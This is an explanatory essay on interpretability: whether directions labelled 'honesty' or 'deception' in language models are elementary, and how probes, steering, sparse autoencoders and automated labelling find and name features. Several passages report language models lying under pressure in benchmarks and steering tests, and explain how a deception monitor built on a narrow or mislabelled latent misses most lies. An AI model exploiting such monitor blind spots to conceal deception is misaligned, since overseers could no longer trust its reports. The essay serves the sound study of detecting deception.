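# Named features in neural networks: can honesty, deception and other labels be broken into elementary components?

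## What is a named feature, and what would make it elementary?

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose settings are learned from text. Between input and output, it computes many intermediate numbers. Nobody chose what these numbers should mean, so interpretability researchers try to work it out. They often find a pattern in the numbers that occurs with some behaviour, and name it with an everyday word such as "honesty", "deception" or "refusal". A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents in these numbers. A label is the word or phrase that a person or another model attaches to the feature.

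Labels from human psychology come with assumptions. Honesty in a person may be one trait or a bundle of habits that usually occur together, and the same doubt applies to a pattern in a network. A monitor that tracks one pattern can detect deception in a model if deception is a single thing, but if there are several kinds, it will miss any that involve other patterns.

### Directions and sums of directions

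At each layer, or stage of the computation, the network turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, typically several thousand, called an activation. We can treat an activation as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives a score for how far the activation points that way. Cosine similarity compares two arrows regardless of length by taking the same sum of products and dividing it by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

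The idea that directions carry meaning became famous in 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that in a network's word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to "queen". Such arithmetic works less consistently than this example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in the usual tests but under 30% in a larger one.

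The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to whole texts and to any feature. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as

f(x) = z1(x)a1 + z2(x)a2 + ... + zM(x)aM

where x is the text, f(x) its activation, each a is a direction, and each z(x) is a number for how strongly the text has the matching feature. Their example is the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". On this hypothesis its activation is a sum: some amount of a direction for tennis, some for Novak Djokovic, some for Rafael Nadal, and further amounts for a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. Almost every other z is zero, because the headline has nothing to do with cats or algebraic geometry.

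Researchers disagree about how widely the hypothesis applies. There is good evidence for a weak version, that some features are directions, but a strong version, that all or nearly all features are, has clear counterexamples. Lee and colleagues list several, including the days of the week, which two language models arrange in a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, and a score along any single line would give some quite different days nearly the same value. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

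Even where a feature does lie along a direction, a researcher can look for the wrong one. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear classifier that used the activations to predict whether a square held a black or a white stone was right only 62–75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifier instead predicted whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network did represent the board, but not in the terms the researchers had first used. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature and set of texts. "The model has an honesty direction" is therefore shorthand for a much narrower claim.

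### Why single neurons are poor units

The simplest candidates for elementary parts are the neurons, the individual entries in the list. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but these seem to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds strongly to several things with no evident connection.

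Superposition is the leading explanation. A space with d dimensions has only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions, as long as some interference between them is acceptable. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a very small network that compressed five features into two dimensions and then reconstructed them. When all the features were active most of the time, the trained network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

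Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon have a cosine similarity of about 0.31, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a false score of 0.31 on each neighbour. If features are rarely active together, a threshold can filter out most of these false scores. Each of the two neurons helps represent several features, so the activation of one neuron alone doesn't clearly show which features are active.

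It is well established that small networks do this. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. They cite work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The evidence that neurons make poor units is therefore stronger than the evidence for superposition, the usual explanation.

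Individual entries are also suspect for a more basic reason. In parts of a language model, notably the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, no operation treats the separate entries as special. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could apply an invertible linear transformation to such activations, undo it in the weights that come next, and get an identical model in which every entry means something else. The meaning of an entry therefore depends on the choice of axes, but one can still track where the transformation sends each direction.

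### Three things that "honesty" can name

We have to settle what "honesty" means before asking whether it is simple or composite. Research on language models uses the word in at least three ways. It can mean that a statement is true. It can describe an act, which is dishonest when the speaker says something they believe is false. It can also mean a lasting tendency of the speaker.

Honesty differs from truth because a person can be sincerely wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a referee who bases a call on a bribe that never took place, though he believes it did. The referee is honest, but his call is not truthful. A liar with mistaken beliefs can likewise say something true while intending to lie.

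*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 items concerns a checkable fact. The model first gets a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the fact, and then neutral questions about the same fact. If its answers to the neutral questions are consistent, they count as its belief. The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, in a setting where the statement is meant to be taken as true. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest on this test (−0.60). Someone who read accuracy scores as honesty scores would have concluded that they were more honest. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may lie at different rates, but the distinction between accuracy and honesty doesn't depend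 on those rates.

The lasting tendency is different again, because it belongs to the model and not to any single answer. Ren and colleagues use the word "propensity" for a tendency to act in certain ways under certain conditions. Their final score for a model describes a propensity, since it summarises the model's behaviour over many prompts.

Ren and colleagues define lying as having three parts: a statement, a belief that differs from it, and an intention that the listener accept the statement. A network's representation of lying may not have those parts. For example, "bachelor" means an unmarried man, but a network could represent bachelors with a single direction that no later step separates into "unmarried" and "man". A short, familiar word may also correspond to more than one thing inside the model.

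### Three possible answers

A direction that a researcher has labelled "honesty" may be an elementary feature, meaning one that can't be divided into simpler features, or it may be a composite. If it is a composite, one part might track whether a claim is true, another whether the speaker believes it, and a third what the listener would like to hear. The direction would then combine these parts in whatever proportions they had in the researcher's examples.

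The remaining possibility is that the label names a disposition, a tendency to behave in certain ways under certain conditions, whatever mechanism produces it. A commuter may be punctual because of an alarm clock, a short walk and a strict employer. "Punctual" is a true description of her, but a search for the part of her that is the punctuality would find nothing. (Whether such a description explains anything is an old quarrel, older than computers.)

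The right answer may depend on which sense of "honesty" is meant. A network could represent the truth of a claim in one direction as it processes the claim. A lasting tendency to be honest is visible only over many conversations, so no single activation has to contain it, although one might if the network carries a constant pattern that shapes all its answers.

### When a decomposition means something

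It would be natural to settle the matter by trying to break the honesty direction into other directions. Put like that, the test is worthless, because it always succeeds. Take two directions a and b at right angles, and let an activation be

h = 0.6a + 0.8b.

Suppose h = 0.6a + 0.8b, where a and b are directions of length 1 at right angles. Then h also has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and its cosine similarity is 0.6 to a and 0.8 to b, so h looks like a composite of a and b. But c = (a + b)/√2 and d = (b − a)/√2 are also directions of length 1 at right angles, and h equals (1.4/√2)c + (0.2/√2)d, or about 0.99c + 0.14d, which is nearly pure c. We can also take h itself as one axis and k = 0.8a − 0.6b as the other. Then h has a single component and a looks composite, because a = 0.6h + 0.8k. Every angle of rotation gives another pair of axes that describes h exactly.

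Every direction in a space with more than one dimension can be decomposed. Finding that honesty is a single direction does not show that it is elementary, because any sum of vectors is itself a single vector. Claiming that a feature is composite or elementary therefore requires a criterion for preferring some decompositions to others, and the literature offers four distinct ones.

The first is sparse description: a good set of directions lets one write each activation with only a few of them. Applying this test takes more than one activation, because a single activation h can always be written with one term by making h an axis. If a and b also occur on their own, writing h, a and b takes four terms in total when a and b are the axes (two for h and one each for the others), and five when h and k are. Peng and colleagues make the same point with a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk out of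 her window every day. A word "sidewalktree" would save her effort until she wanted to mention a tree on its own and had to say "sidewalktree" with "nosidewalk" added.

Peng and colleagues also prove a general result under three assumptions: activations are sums of at most K directions from a set of M, no small group of these directions comes close to cancelling out, and the texts cover every combination of K features with strengths that vary freely. Then no other set of directions describes the activations exactly with fewer than K per text, and any smaller set must use at least 2K for some text. In that sense, the original set is unique. Peng and colleagues are careful to add that this does not prove that elementary features exist. One could even read such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the assumptions.

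The premise about combinations is really a second criterion, separate variation across inputs. If trees and sidewalks never occurred apart, no amount of data could show that there were two features. A milder case is more troublesome in practice. Suppose that one feature never occurs without another, as potatoes never come up without food. Then, for any suitable number λ,

z1·a1 + z2·a2 = (z1 + λz2)·a1 + z2·(a2 − λa1),

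with food as feature 1 and potatoes as feature 2. Both sides give the same activation with the same number of terms, so the data cannot say how much "food" the potato direction contains. The same holds for honesty. If every lie in a researcher's examples is also a false statement, a direction for lying can absorb any amount of a direction for falsehood. Honest mistakes would show the falsehood direction by itself, but only lies that happen to be true could show how much of it the lying direction contains.

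Variation concerns what is in the activations, but Lee and colleagues insist that whether the model uses it is a separate question. A third criterion therefore asks for separate causal effects, meaning that changing one part should change some of the model's behaviour and leave the rest alone. This evidence is harder to get and easy to over-interpret. Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition of a feature, but they warn that a direction which pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only representation of refusal, or all of it. An elementary feature, a blend and one contributor to a broad disposition could all pass such a test.

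The last of the four criteria is separate meaning. Elhage and colleagues call a representation decomposable when the meaning of each feature does not depend on the values of the others. They contrast the features "cat" and "car" with the mixtures "cat+car" and "cat−car". Mathematically the mixtures work just as well, because the original scores can be recovered from them by addition and subtraction. But a picture with both a cat and a car scores zero on "cat−car", and so does a picture with neither, so a reader learns little from that score without also knowing the "cat+car" score. Of the four criteria, this one is the closest to what people want from a label, but it is also the least objective, because it depends on human understanding and a network may well use units that nobody has a word for.

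The four criteria can disagree. For example, two parts might vary separately across texts but feed the same later computation in the same way, which would make them two components by one criterion and a single component by another. A feature is therefore elementary only relative to a stated criterion.

The most demanding version of the idea requires a full inventory of elementary units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if no other set would do as well (unique), it includes everything the network represents (complete), and none of its units divides into smaller ones (atomic). They argue that sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn such inventories from data, do not find canonical units, but they leave open whether such units exist. "Honesty" could still name an atomic feature in a model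 whose full inventory nobody ever completes. One good split is enough to show that a feature is composite, while the claim that it is atomic remains provisional, because a later attempt to split it could succeed.

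## How are features found inside a network?

Some methods for finding features start with a name, such as "honesty". A researcher collects text in which a model is honest and text in which it isn't, then looks for a direction in the model's activations that separates the two. In other methods, an algorithm first learns a large set of directions from the activations, and somebody names them afterwards.

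### Starting from a name

The simplest recipe is the difference of means. Average the activations of the positive examples (h⁺), average those of the negative examples (h⁻), and subtract:

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻).

Dividing w by its length gives a direction, and projecting a new activation onto it gives a score.

A linear probe learns its direction by repeated correction. The usual kind, logistic regression, turns the projection into a probability that the example is positive, p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)). Training then adjusts w to make the average of

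−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

as small as possible, where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Researchers often apply it to the differences between matched pairs of activations. PCA subtracts the average difference from each one, giving d1, d2, ..., and the leading component is the vector v of length one that maximises (v·d1)² + (v·d2)² + ...

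These recipes can disagree even on simple data. Suppose activations have two entries, with honest texts giving (1 + n, n) and dishonest texts giving (−1 + n, n), where n varies between texts for reasons unrelated to honesty. The difference of means is (2, 0), which picks out the entry that honesty changes. A probe does better with (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry cancels n and leaves 1 or −1, even though honesty doesn't affect the second entry. The best direction for detecting a feature is therefore not always the direction in which the feature moves the activation.

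The usual measure of detection is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. AUROC does not depend on how rare the positives are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms if only one conversation in a thousand contains a lie.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) used PCA to find the best-known honesty direction. The researchers gave chat models true statements, each once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. Both versions contained the same statement, so subtracting one activation from the other removed most of what depended on it. PCA subtracts the average first, which would have removed what all the differences had in common, so the researchers reversed the sign of every other difference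 before applying it. On new examples, the resulting direction distinguished the two instructions more than 90% of the time.

Zou and colleagues then built a lie detector by adding up the scores from 20 middle layers. In one conversation, a model played a student who had thrown out the teacher's gradebook and had to report his own grade. The detector responded when the model lied, but also when it merely discussed lying. It even responded a little to the honest answer, "D-". The model had given the letter D a probability of only 39.8%, with 37.3% for C, which Zou and colleagues took as a sign of potential dishonesty. They may be right, but a detector that responds to lying as a topic might well respond to an honest answer in this conversation too. They left a full evaluation to later work.

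### A direction always comes back

These methods produce a direction even when there is no feature to find. Two sets of texts almost never have identical average activations, so subtracting one average from the other almost always gives a direction. PCA always has a leading component, and logistic regression always ends with some set of weights.

If activations are sums of feature directions, as the linear representation hypothesis holds, we can write down what the difference of means contains:

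w = Δ1·a1 + Δ2·a2 + ... + ΔM·aM,

where each a is a feature's direction and each Δ is the average strength of that feature in the positive texts minus its average strength in the negative ones. Every feature that differs on average is included. Suppose that, in going from the dishonest prompts to the honest ones, "this claim is true" rises by 2 while "I have been told to deceive" and "I am playing a role" each fall by 1. Then w = 2a1 − a2 − a3. A researcher who had only w could not tell that three features went into it.

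Testing a probe on new examples shows whether it has merely fitted its training data. With several thousand dimensions and a hundred examples, a probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, but a probe fitted to random labels fails on new data. (Zou and colleagues typically used between 5 and 128 examples.) The test does not show whether the probe's direction is a blend of several features. Suppose we call a text "blorpish" if it mentions both Tuesday and accordions. The difference of means between blorpish texts and ordinary ones would give a blorpishness direction, and it would probably do very well on new blorpish texts, which also mention both. Texts about accordions on other days would expose the blend. A researcher who starts from a name has to think of such cases in advance, which is much harder for honesty than for a made-up word.

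### Steering and ablation

A score that predicts a behaviour may have nothing to do with its cause, so researchers also change the activations and watch what happens. Steering adds a multiple of a direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength and may be negative. Ablation removes whatever the activation already has along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

When Zou and colleagues added the honesty direction, a model that had been asked to lie named Everest as the highest mountain. When they subtracted it, an honest model placed the highest mountain in the United States. A fixed direction, built in the same way from truthful and untruthful prompts, had a weaker effect on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters from 31.0% to only 34.1%. Recomputing the difference between the two prompts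 for each question raised accuracy to 47.9%. This suggests that the useful change varies from question to question, so no fixed direction can capture it.

A direction can do well at detection but poorly at steering or ablation. Zou and colleagues compared several directions for utility, meaning how good a situation is for the person in it. Logistic regression gave the most accurate predictions, but steering along its direction changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. Another direction, found by subtracting one prompt's activations from those of a contrasting prompt, predicted and steered well, but removing it didn't noticeably lower accuracy. The difference of means did best across all three tests.

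Successful steering shows that moving activations along v is enough to change the behaviour, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour that way, because a large α can push activations well outside their ordinary range. If ablating v stops a behaviour, the model probably depended on something along v, although ablation can also damage other things. If ablation has no effect, the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

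Neither adding a direction nor ablating it can show that the direction is elementary. Suppose v = 0.6a + 0.8b, where a and b are unit vectors at right angles. Adding 5v adds 3a and 4b, but the behaviour may depend only on b. Ablating v from an activation that consists only of a leaves 0.64a − 0.48b, which weakens a and also introduces a negative amount of b.

If the model isn't already showing the behaviour, steering can only test whether the direction induces it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) used only such cases, so it treats suppression, which is usually what matters for safety, as a separate question that needs its own test.

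It can also be unclear what steering has changed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Road To Honest AI* raises this doubt about the power-seeking direction from *Representation Engineering*. A model steered along that direction talked of taking over the digital world, but it may only have become more likely to mention power. A few sentences of output can't show whether its disposition to seek power also changed.

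### Starting from the data

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions by trying to rebuild another network's activations from them. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, an encoder first computes how active each latent is on an activation x:

f_i = ReLU(w_i·x + b_i),

where w_i and b_i are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then adds up the latents' directions, d_1 to d_M, in those amounts, plus a learned constant vector c:

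x̂ = c + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + ... + f_M·d_M.

Training lowers a loss with two terms. If the directions have length one, it is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + ... + f_M).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity, so that most latents stay at zero on any one input.

A small example shows how the two terms work together. Let activations have two entries, let the dictionary be d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8), and set every constant to zero. Let x = (1.2, 1.6), and let the encoder start with the same three directions as the decoder. The encoder computes 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. All three are positive, so the decoder returns 1.2d1 + 1.6d2 + 2d3 = (2.4, 3.2), which is twice x. The squared error is 4, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.48.

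Training adjusts the encoder to reduce this loss. Both 1.2d1 + 1.6d2 and 2d3 rebuild x exactly, but the first has a penalty of 0.28 and the second has a penalty of 0.2, so the loss is lower with the single latent. It falls slightly further if f3 decreases from 2 to 1.95, because the penalty shrinks by more than the error grows. This kind of SAE therefore tends to underestimate how active its latents are. The TopK variant removes the penalty and keeps only the K largest encoder outputs. With K = 1, it would keep the 2.0 and rebuild x exactly.

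The loss favors descriptions that use few active latents, regardless of what those latents mean. A frequent combination of features can therefore get its own latent, and a larger dictionary tends to split broad latents into narrower ones. People, or more often language models, label the latents afterwards from the texts that activate them.

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

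Some of the live latents responded to lying and deception, and steering with them changed the model's output in related ways. Templeton and colleagues warn against concluding much from this. A model can encode information about lies without producing any, and a latent for deception might be part of that information.

### Tracing how latents feed one another

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder is a similar small network that stands in for a step of the computation. It takes the input to one of the model's processing blocks, usually the MLP (the part of a layer that works on each token separately), and uses sparse latents to predict that block's output.

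Researchers can draw an attribution graph for a prompt if they have a transcoder at every layer. The nodes are the active latents, and each arrow estimates how much an earlier latent contributed to a later one. This estimate is roughly the earlier latent's activity multiplied by the later latent's sensitivity to it. Tracing the arrows back from a word in the output gives a possible explanation of how the model produced that word. The explanation applies to one prompt, and it describes the transcoders, which only approximate the model.

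Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, used such graphs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Each of their 100 prompts gave the model a secret word, said it should stay hidden (the wording varied), and then asked for it. They counted a refusal to reveal the word as deception. Starting from words such as "private" and "confidential", they followed the arrows and noted latents related to secrecy or concealment. They kept the 112 that could flip the model's answer when steered.

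Steering against the ten most common latents made the model reveal the word in every case where it had been hiding it. Steering towards them made it hide the word in only 21% of the cases where it had been revealing it. It also made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had been hiding it, the opposite of what we would expect from the latents' labels. Steering seems more to have disrupted the model generally than to have controlled deception, and Lim and colleagues tried only one steering strength.

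The comparison groups are more informative. Two latents, labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", had the most outgoing connections in the graph. Negative steering with this pair worked in 100% of cases, compared with an average of 45.8% for other pairs from the top ten. This is reasonable evidence that the two latents matter for keeping a secret in this model. It is much weaker evidence about lying, because keeping a password private on instruction involves no false statement.

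### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights, the learned numbers that turn one set of activations into the next. One can write any weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces,

W = u1v1ᵀ + u2v2ᵀ + ...,

where each piece measures how far an activation points along one vector, v, and writes the result along another vector, u. As with activations, countless different sums give the same matrix, so the method needs a reason to prefer one of them. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each must be as simple as possible, each input should need only a few, and removing any combination of the rest must leave the output unchanged.

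The last of these is the most demanding. Suppose two pieces push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output, so the method has to count both as needed.

Two versions appeared in 2025. The attribution-based one used gradients (estimates of how much the output would respond to a small change) to identify which pieces the network needed for a given input. The stochastic one reduced supposedly unneeded pieces by random amounts during training and checked that the output stayed about the same. Both recovered mechanisms that researchers had planted or already understood in toy models.

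Their successor, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), uses an adversary to find the removals that would damage the output most, and trains the pieces to withstand them. Applied to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the size of Qwen3-4B, the method yielded roughly 10,000 pieces in use. On average, 205 of them were needed at each position in a text. Fidelity is still limited, since with only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training computation.

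One example from Bushnaq and colleagues shows why the adversary matters. They first looked for a small set of pieces that could by themselves produce "her" after "The princess lost", and found six, arranged in two pathways. One carried the femaleness of "princess" forward, and the other responded to the verb and favoured a pronoun. Those six pieces gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the original model. But when an adversary chose how much of the other pieces to put back, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that had to withstand such choices kept 150 pieces, and even then the probability fell to 0.443.

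The six pieces are enough to produce the word, but they leave out most of what the model does, including suppressing other possible words. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits share this flaw, because the researchers looked for small sets of pieces that were sufficient without testing them adversarially. If they are right, a short, readable account of how a model lies deserves some suspicion.

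Nobody has yet decomposed honesty in this way. The worked examples concern pronouns, closing brackets and emotion words. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* describes how to save computation by decomposing only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of texts, which might eventually make it practical to decompose larger models.

### Do the elaborate methods beat the simple ones?

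*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many of these methods on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google. The concepts came from the labels of existing SAE latents, and each method that needed examples got up to 144 per concept. For steering, another language model gave the output three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

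| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
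| LoRA (a cheap form of further training) | not tested | 0.615 |

The probe and the difference of means were equally good at detection, but the probe steered less than half as well, as one would expect from the two-entry example. PCA's low score is only weak evidence against the honesty direction, because Wu and colleagues paired activations at random, while Zou and colleagues paired activations from the same text under opposite instructions.

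A classifier that counted words, using nothing from inside the model, scored 0.914 on the detection test, so most of these concepts could be recognised from vocabulary. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence about features as abstract as honesty. The SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when labelled examples were used to choose the latent, which suggests that many of the SAE's labels were poor. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering.

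Later work has been kinder to SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents in Gemma-2-9B to the topic tags that users had put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, and kept the 50 best matches that also passed a rough test of steering ability. To steer, they clamped one latent, setting its activity to a fixed value α and leaving the rest of the activation alone:

x′ = x + (α − f_i)·d_i.

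On several forums, this came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*, although prompting was still better. The result shows that some latents have the effects expected from their labels. The test is more lenient than *AxBench* because it measures how well the best-matched latents steer, not whether an SAE can supply a latent for any given concept. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage", more useful in research than in a product.

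Their method uses labelled data to choose among latents that an SAE learned without labels. This combination is now common. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) cites a group of recent methods that use contrasting datasets to select and weight latents.

In the 2026 position paper *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues try to reconcile the good and bad results for SAEs by arguing that the bad ones come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept. Besides *AxBench*, they cite a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than classifiers that used the activations directly, even when data were scarce or the labels were noisy. This is unsurprising, because the latents are computed from the activations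 and can't contain any extra information about the concept.

SAEs have given good results on tasks where the researcher is looking for an unknown concept, such as which properties of a headline predict how many people will click on it. A probe needs somebody to propose a property first, whereas an SAE supplies a long list of candidates. Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that the division isn't strict, since SAEs have also had some recent successes with known concepts.

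A researcher who wants to detect a kind of lie that they can already define and illustrate should probably start with a difference of means or a probe. But if honesty has parts, those parts are still unknown, and comparing honest and dishonest text will separate only the ones that the researcher thought to vary.

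## How does a feature get its name, and how far can the name be trusted?

An SAE gives each latent a direction but no name. A dictionary can have millions of latents, too many for people to read through, so researchers usually have one language model write the labels and another grade them.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, followed a typical procedure. For each latent, they collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, to describe what the passages had in common. They then put together 100 test passages, of which 50 activated the latent at various strengths and 50 were random passages that didn't activate it. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini read the description and guessed, for each passage, whether the latent was active. The score is the share of correct guesses. In the notation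 of *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), it is

score = (1/M)(1[ŷ1 = y1] + 1[ŷ2 = y2] + ... + 1[ŷM = yM]),

where M is the number of passages, y is 1 if the latent is active on a passage and 0 if it isn't, ŷ is the guess, and each bracket counts as 1 when the two agree. Random guessing would score 0.5. The labels of an ordinary SAE averaged 0.90.

The recipe has several variants. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe one in which the labelling model also sees texts that activate the latent weakly, so it is less likely to describe something that all the texts share. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, mostly used a score called fuzzing. A model is given the label and passages with some words marked, and has to tell which passages have markers around the words that really activated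 the latent. In an older method, simulation, the model predicts how strongly the latent activates, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Simulation takes much more compute.

### How a poor label gets a good score

The texts that activate a latent most strongly rarely settle what it responds to. Peng, Movva and colleagues give the example of a latent labeled "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress", from an SAE for speeches in the US Congress. Most of the sample texts fit that label. But every sample also contains a form of "do" or "action", including one that merely recommends doing something, so the label "Talk of doing or not doing things" would fit at least as well. A sentence such as "My doctor told me to do nothing for a week" could distinguish between the two labels, but it is unlikely to appear in a speech to Congress.

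In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top examples for a neuron in the early language model BERT seemed to share one clear theme, but that top examples from a different collection of text seemed to share a different theme, just as clear. A label based on top examples therefore depends on the collection of text as well as the latent, and it may not apply to other text.

Top examples are also a poor guide to weaker activations. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four latents on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies it). The labels fitted strong activations well, but the fit got worse as activations weakened. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues reply that the largest activations affect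 the model most, which is a fair point if the aim is to explain its output. But a deception monitor also has to handle weak activations, for which the label is least reliable.

These ratings measure specificity (how reliably the concept is present when the latent is active), not sensitivity (how reliably the latent is active when the concept is present). Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity much harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept. They made only a basic check that the bridge latent responded to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

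A label that is too broad can still score well, which matters a great deal for honesty and deception. Suppose a latent responds only to lying under oath but is labelled "lying". In a test like the one Korznikov and colleagues used, all 50 activating passages involve lying, so the judge gets them right. The other 50 are random, and perhaps one mentions another kind of lie, which the judge gets wrong. The label scores 0.99, yet a monitor that relied on this latent to detect lying would miss nearly every lie told outside a courtroom. The test would have exposed the problem if the inactive passages had included lies to spouses, customers and teachers.

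### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

As a more drastic check, Heap and colleagues took the Pythia models, open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the learned parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The randomized models can't predict text. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on these models' activations, then had Llama 3.1 70B label the latents and score the labels.

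For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the random networks overlapped with those of the trained one. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models. A 2023 study of single-layer networks also found that the scores separated trained networks from random ones quite well. The scores fell to about chance in a control that gave each occurrence of a word fresh random noise as its input.

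One possible explanation for the control's result is that a random network still receives the same vector each time the same word appears, and much of that regularity remains after the random calculations that follow. An SAE can therefore find a latent that is active on "rabbit" and on little else. The label "the word 'rabbit'" is accurate and its high score is justified, but the score doesn't show that the network has learned a concept.

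Heap and colleagues did find a measurement that separated the two kinds of network. For each latent, they worked out what share p of its total activity fell on each distinct token in its top examples, and computed the entropy

H = −(p1 log p1 + p2 log p2 + ...).

With logarithms to base 2, a latent that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activity equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if later latents respond to more abstract properties, but tended to stay low in the random models. Measuring entropy would be a simple first check on any latent labeled "deception", since a detector for the words "lie" and "lied" could easily get that label and a high score for it.

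Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, and altered the SAE instead. In one version, each latent's decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. The labels scored 0.88 on average, almost as high as the unrestricted SAE's 0.90.

A label that describes which texts activate a latent could still be good even if the latent's direction were mostly random, mainly because the encoder, which determines when a latent is active, was free to learn in this version. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a random direction r can also be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction at right angles to r, so the SAE could still learn a good deal by choosing u.

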